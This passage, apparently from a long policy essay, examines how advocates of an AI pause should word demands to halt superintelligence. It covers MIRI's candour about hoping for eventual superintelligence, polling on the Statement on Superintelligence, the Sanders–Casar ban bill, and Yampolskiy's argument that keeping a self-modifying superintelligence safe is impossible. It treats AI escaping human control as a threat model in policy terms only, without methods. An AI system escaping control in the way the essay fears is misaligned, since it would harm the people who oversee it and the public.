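But the shared assumptions may matter more than the policy disagreement to someone judging MIRI's aims. A listener who doesn't want posthumans to inherit the Earth won't be much reassured to learn that Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about when to start. And Yudkowsky, unlike many of the people Brennan defends, does hold the transhumanist beliefs that Torres attributes to him.

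Brennan also criticises Torres for opposing much more than superintelligence. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan, who takes a daily pill for an otherwise unbearable disease, asks what would happen to premature babies on ventilators, but allows that Torres may not mean the call literally. People can want a permanent ban on superintelligence without being hostile to technology. The doctor who loves vaccines and never wants superintelligence might be reassured to hear that pause advocates are pro-technology, but alarmed to hear that they want superintelligence eventually.

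### What openness can and can't fix

Torres complains that the hope for eventual superintelligence is concealed and that the hope itself is wrong. Advocates can answer the first complaint by stating the hope plainly in the main text. That doesn't answer the second complaint, and it will reveal the hope to people who share Torres's objection but had never heard that advocates held it.

Whether a campaign loses more supporters by stating this aim or by staying silent depends on how many would find out anyway and how strongly they object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has 100 supporters who would rather nobody ever built superintelligence. If it tells them at the start that it wants superintelligence eventually, 10 leave. If it says nothing and they all find out from a hostile article, 40 leave, because they also feel deceived. Silence then loses more supporters if over a quarter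 of them are likely to see such an article. But if most of them object to the aim as strongly as Torres does, 40 might leave on being told and 50 on finding out. Silence then loses more only if over four-fifths of them are likely to find out.

People seem increasingly likely to find out about MIRI's hopes. In November 2026 Torres complained that journalists keep giving a platform to people in the movement, including Soares, while many seem to know little about its worldview. A week later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for an institute to oppose the movement and expressed hope of influencing young progressives entering Congress. If that succeeds, some legislators may first hear about MIRI's hopes from someone who regards those hopes as a plan for human extinction, so MIRI would do better to tell them first.

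### MIRI's own standard of candour

MIRI has set itself a higher standard than avoiding lies. In its 2024 communications strategy, it describes itself as "direct and blunt and honest" and promises the "full unvarnished message". It says that advisers urged it to protect its credibility by not seeming weird, and that it ignored them. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it, as long as it kept its reputation for being straightforward.

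MIRI's leaders hope that superhuman minds will one day fill the stars. This is among their strangest beliefs, and among those they display least prominently to the general public. Giving it little prominence seems to have saved them some credibility, whether or not they intended that.

The same strategy document contains an innocent explanation. MIRI announced plans in it for a short book and for a detailed online reference covering "nuance and complexity" that the book would have to omit, so the authors moved material online under a public plan. Leaving something out also isn't always dishonest, since an engineer can honestly warn that a bridge will collapse without saying what she would like to build in its place.

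But suppose the engineer asks the town to close the bridge with no fixed reopening date, and hopes it will one day carry a motorway through the town. People who would hate the motorway might still want the bridge closed, and they would be annoyed to find her plans in a footnote. MIRI's demand resembles hers, because a halt has to end somehow or last forever, and MIRI wants it to end in superintelligence. The footnotes and web pages clear MIRI of lying, but they don't give the full unvarnished message to readers who would object to that ending. A sentence or two in the body of the book would have met that standard without weakening the argument much.

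### A campaigner's view of the futurists

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a grassroots group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI. Around June 2026, in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira that being called Luddites "used to just kill" Yudkowsky and his colleagues, because they had always been the futurists and "that was their whole identity". She thinks that they have since become used to it, but that Yudkowsky took longer than necessary to accept that governments should step in.

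If she is right, advocates from this background should be wary of their own sense of how badly the Luddite charge needs an answer. People hurt by an insult tend to overestimate how much everyone else cares about it. An advocate may tell an audience "I love technology" when they never doubted it, partly for his own comfort.

Elmore also told Shapira that Yudkowsky "kinda can't bring himself to do more populist stuff" and prefers the company of people he would call smart nerds. She isn't a neutral witness, because the two had recently fallen out over her public shaming of people who work at AI companies, which he compared to executing prisoners of war. MIRI had also given a more practical reason for leaving mass campaigning to others. Its 2024 strategy said that protests and grassroots advocacy didn't suit its strengths and that it was glad others were making progress there. Elmore also credits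 Yudkowsky with changing his mind when that was painful. PauseAI US held launch events for his book in about four American cities, and she says she still hears every day of people who join because they read it.

She distrusts people who won't stop AI development, especially those at AI companies who hope to bring about a new era without asking anyone else. Her distrust has little to do with whether people hope for superintelligence later. She said that both PauseAI and MIRI think there might one day be a way to build superintelligence that benefits people. She compared AI development to a speeding train that she would stop first, and then "maybe we restart it and we go somewhere cool eventually". She did not advise MIRI to stop saying that it is pro-technology or that it wants superintelligence eventually.

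Elmore did complain that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly reviews of AI news, gushes about how much he enjoys Anthropic's model Claude. Mowshowitz puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70 percent, according to Shapira, and Elmore said that warning of death while adoring the product spreads "a very harmful idea". Shapira defended him as a trusted analyst who keeps repeating how dangerous AI is. But Elmore's complaint suggests that advocates take a risk when they use their favourite chatbots to show that they are pro-technology, because listeners may conclude that someone so delighted can't be very frightened. Advocates could make the same point with vaccines or solar panels without that risk.

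Elmore has also met people who are inclined to favour a pause but feel that it is "too weird" not to support a new technology. The pro-technology claim might help such people see that they can oppose one technology without opposing the rest. PauseAI US tries to help them another way, by introducing them to people who already favour a pause.

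## How to word the demand for a halt

Elmore would halt AI development first and decide later whether to resume it. Anyone drafting a treaty or law has to be more exact, because the text must either say what would end the halt or leave that open. Saying that advocates want superintelligence eventually helps explain some versions of the demand and contradicts others.

### Four forms of the demand

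A demand for a halt can specify how long the halt should last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with powerful technologies, published an open letter about AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. FLI asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, but the labs did not pause. People who wanted superintelligence and people who dreaded it could both sign, because a six-month pause left open whether to build it. But six months is far too short for the safety work that MIRI has in mind.

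Zvi Mowshowitz refused to sign that letter but was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz (2025) says he was wrong to be glad. He complains that for years opponents have used the letter to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if everyone who worries had wanted a pause in 2023.

MIRI asks for a halt with no end date, which would last until the governments that agreed to it decide to lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed something similar for the construction of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill, which would let construction resume only after Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". When a demand has no end date, people will ask what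 everyone is waiting for. Advocates can answer by saying that they want superintelligence eventually, though this doesn't tell people how long the wait will be.

A demand for a conditional prohibition includes what would have to change for the ban to end. PauseAI US asks for this kind of prohibition, despite its name. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore describes a treaty to pause the most advanced AI until "representative oversight" exists and development can continue safely. Advocates can add that they want superintelligence eventually, but they don't need to, because the demand already includes the conditions under which the ban could end.

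Torres wants a permanent ban, and in Truthdig names the activist group Stop AI as another supporter. An advocate who asks for a permanent ban can't consistently say that humanity should build superintelligence one day.

| Form | Who asks for it | What would end it | Who decides | The eventual-superintelligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | The 2023 open letter | A date | Whoever sets the date | Fits, but adds little |
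| Halt with no end date | MIRI | A decision to lift it | The governments that agreed to it | Fits, and helps explain the purpose |
| Conditional prohibition | The Statement on Superintelligence, PauseAI US | Meeting the conditions, then a decision to lift it | Often left unsaid | Fits, but isn't needed |
| Permanent ban | Torres, Stop AI, the Sanders–Casar bill | Repeal or collapse | A later legislature, or whoever breaks the ban | Contradicts it |

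### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched the best-known conditional prohibition, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that people will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

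The call for a prohibition has an unusually mixed list of signatories. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, Prince Harry, and an adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures.

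The wording helps explain how they could all sign. "Not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but leaves open whether they are sufficient. People who want superintelligence can read the sentence as a list of what remains to be done, while people who never want it can sign and still oppose lifting the ban once both conditions are met.

FLI published a poll with the Statement, and it shows the public divided in much the same way. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters first told people that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They also told them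 that critics warn of extreme risks while proponents promise enormous benefits.

The pollsters classed 64 percent of adults as "not bought in", a label that covered two different answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent gave answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and 16 percent would let companies develop it in the ordinary course of business or as quickly as possible.

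FLI blurred this division in its publicity. Hardin's announcement says all of the 64 percent think nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement" that it is safe and controllable, though almost half of them had said it should never be developed. In the same announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 percent want it developed "as quickly as possible", so Tegmark's 95 percent seems to be everybody else, including people who were undecided or content with ordinary business.

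The split matters more than the total when choosing words. An advocate who says "we want superintelligence eventually" disagrees with 30 percent of adults, who are also the people most likely to support a ban. The 34 percent would accept superintelligence on a condition, which is weaker than hoping for it. Superintelligence still has some appeal, since 58 percent in the same poll thought that ending disease, ageing and death would be a good reason to develop superhuman AI, though 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

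People may also prefer the Statement's conditions to the word "prohibition". In a June poll about advanced AI, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is a harder test than asking people whether they want something to be safe first.

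### What the signatories disagree about

In Hardin's announcement, Bengio explains what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, says the Statement only proposes requiring adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Moore says the same and adds that creating it would be immoral. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that nobody could understand or control superintelligence, by definition. If he is right, nobody could ever meet the first condition.

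If scientists announced next year that they knew how to build superintelligence safely, presumably Bengio would want to go ahead and Moore would not. They can work together until then without settling the matter. But a spokesperson would misrepresent one of them by telling a reporter that the signatories want superintelligence eventually, or that they never want it. The spokesperson can truthfully say, "We disagree about that, and we agree that nobody should build it now."

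The Statement also doesn't specify who decides whether its conditions are met, which scientists count, how many must agree, or how to measure "strong" buy-in. By the poll's figures, public buy-in is far from strong, but a government could commission a poll more likely to show support.

MIRI's version of the claim includes only one of the two conditions, since it mentions safety but not public consent. Elmore asks for representative oversight as well as safety, and many people who signed the Statement may care about consent just as much. An advocate who talks to them about building superintelligence "someday" should say "once it is safe and people have agreed to it", or they may think the plan is to go ahead without their consent.

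Supporters of a halt also disagree about how much AI work must stop in the meantime. Mowshowitz signed the Statement because he understood it to let companies keep building ordinary AI and to rule out only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. MIRI expects a lasting ban to stop most AI research. Both could endorse the Statement and still disagree about what a law should prohibit.

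The investor Albert Wenger had also refused to support earlier calls for a pause, but he changed his mind for different reasons. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, he writes that he had hoped AI labs would make more progress on alignment and that society would prepare. Then, within about a month, capabilities moved "way beyond what anyone is prepared for". He signed to buy time for the research he helps fund, which includes attempts to raise AI models with good values instead of correcting them after training.

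Wenger makes the pro-technology claim, saying he wants "a future of high automation and human thriving", and he can point to projects he has funded. He doesn't say that he wants superintelligence. He also doesn't credit the Statement's wording with changing his mind, and he calls it a "pause", the word FLI had avoided. His account suggests that some technologists will sign when events frighten them, regardless of how carefully the text is worded.

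### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that combines two of the four forms. The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's proposed limit. The sponsors' summary gives no such end condition for the ban on superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence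 but give it no power to approve one. Although the ban is worded to apply "permanently", a later Congress could repeal it, as it can any statute.

The two sponsors defend this permanent ban with reasons that might not always apply. Sanders wants to prevent "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Casar, quoted by Narativ, wants to make sure "we never get to the place" where people can't shut machines down. If somebody learned to control a superintelligence, neither reason would apply to it, but the bill would still forbid it because its definition includes any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks.

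An advocate who wants superintelligence eventually could still support the bill, hoping that a later generation will be able to repeal it. But she would have to say that she disagrees with the word "permanently". Otherwise she would give Torres, who already accuses MIRI's leaders of concealment, a much better example of it.

The bill also makes the pro-technology claim harder to defend. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill also bans any system with even one "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate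 such research, so by their description the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. Its supporters therefore can't easily claim to oppose only AI that doesn't exist yet.

The ban lost at least one potential ally. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". He didn't say whether a provision for lifting the ban would have won his support. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thinks Republicans might support it. Supporters of such a ban wouldn't have to agree on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

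### Could anyone ever meet the condition?

MIRI holds that alignment is possible in principle. Torres disagrees, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Truthdig quotes. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence, unlike ordinary software, would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so its makers would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last. He compares this device to a perpetual motion machine.

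The comparison is incomplete because physicists rule out perpetual motion on the basis of well-tested laws, and Yampolskiy cites no such law about safety in the passage that Torres quotes. His argument works if every new version brings a similar risk. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, the chance of getting through 1,000 versions is about 1 in 23,000. But if the first version has a 1 percent risk and each later version has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 percent however many versions follow. So the dispute is partly about whether a safe superintelligence could make its successors safer still, or could stop changing itself. Nobody has shown that it could, including MIRI with its "in principle" claim.

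The same arithmetic counts against a permanent ban, which also has to work for ever. A ban with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Torres could answer that inspectors might catch a breach and repair the ban, whereas nobody could repair the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer the ban while it holds, but it doesn't make the ban permanent.

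If Yampolskiy is right and scientists recognise it, they will never reach the consensus the Statement requires, and the conditional prohibition will last as long as governments enforce it. Torres would still have reason to want the word "permanent", both because scientists might agree and be mistaken and because Torres thinks even a controllable superintelligence would lead to the end of our species.

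### When AI companies say the same thing

An advocate who says superintelligence would be wonderful once it is safe sounds a lot like Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 23 September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI, managed badly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked for international safeguards and praised what the technology could do for people (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

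The best reason to think that the eventual-superintelligence claim muddies the demand is that it can make the dispute look like one about timing. If MIRI and the companies both want safe superintelligence, an onlooker may conclude that they disagree only about when to build it. That sounds like a technical matter, and the companies employ many of the people who understand it best. One of them could announce that its latest methods are good enough to meet the condition for ending the halt. Advocates who say "never" don't have this problem, because no company announcement would satisfy them.

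The companies' record makes this worry practical. According to Sanders' office, Meta said that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems outran their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. The sponsors of a ban are not neutral judges of this, but the promises did have the weakness they describe, since each company decided for itself whether its condition applied. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

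If outsiders judge whether the condition for ending a halt has been met, advocates and AI companies have a large disagreement that goes beyond timing, even if both want superintelligence eventually. Drug companies and regulators both want safe medicines, but a company may not sell a drug until the regulator approves it, however confident its own chemists are. Likewise, under the Statement, a lab that felt sure of its methods would still have to stop, because there is no scientific consensus that anyone can build superintelligence safely. The companies want to continue while they work on safety, but advocates of a halt want them to stop until others are satisfied.

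The reply depends on who the outsiders are. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same UN meeting that worries about control are no reason to pause AI. A government that shared his view could appoint a panel and get its approval to lift the ban within weeks. A carefully worded demand would therefore bar scientists with a financial stake in AI companies from the panel and require several countries to agree before anyone lifted the ban.

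But the reply is a defence of the condition, which is separate from the claim that advocates want superintelligence eventually. Advocates can demand an outside judgement of safety and public consent without saying whether they hope superintelligence will one day be allowed, just as a regulator can refuse to approve a drug without saying she hopes it will eventually be sold.

### One appeal written three ways

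This version omits the claim:

> Several companies are trying to build AI far more capable than any human. Nobody knows how to control such a machine, and it could kill us all. We ask governments to stop this work everywhere, by treaty. The ban should last until independent scientists in many countries agree that people can build such AI safely, and the public agrees that they should. Until then, you could keep using today's AI.

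Bengio and Moore could both sign this. Its weak point is the word "until", which leads people to ask what the speaker hopes for. If she privately wants superintelligence and a journalist finds out, the appeal looks evasive. Opponents can also say that she is holding back progress. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warned that a ban would deny people lower prices and medical breakthroughs. The last sentence of the appeal doesn't answer that warning, because it promises only the AI that people already have.

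In the second version the text stays the same, and each speaker prepares an answer in case somebody asks whether she wants superintelligence eventually:

> Yes, I do, if independent scientists agree it is safe and the public agrees to it. That could take generations. Others in this campaign hope it never happens, and you can support the ban either way.

The answer begins with "I" because another speaker may honestly have to say no. An opponent can choose when to ask, perhaps late in a hostile interview, and then present the reply as a confession. Supporters who never thought to ask may first hear the reply from that opponent and feel misled. Fumbling the answer will make both problems worse.

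The third version puts the claim first:

> We hope people will one day build AI far more capable than we are, because it could help cure diseases and end poverty. But nobody knows how to control such a machine today, and it could kill us all. We ask governments to stop this work everywhere, by treaty, until independent scientists in many countries agree that people can build it safely and the public agrees that they should. Until then, you could keep using the AI you have today.

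This wording makes the speaker's hopes clear, but Moore couldn't sign it, and the 30 percent of adults who never want superhuman AI would disagree with its first sentence. An AI executive could agree with that sentence, and so could someone who wants to race China. President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a listener who has just heard how much good superintelligence could do may wonder why her own country should wait.
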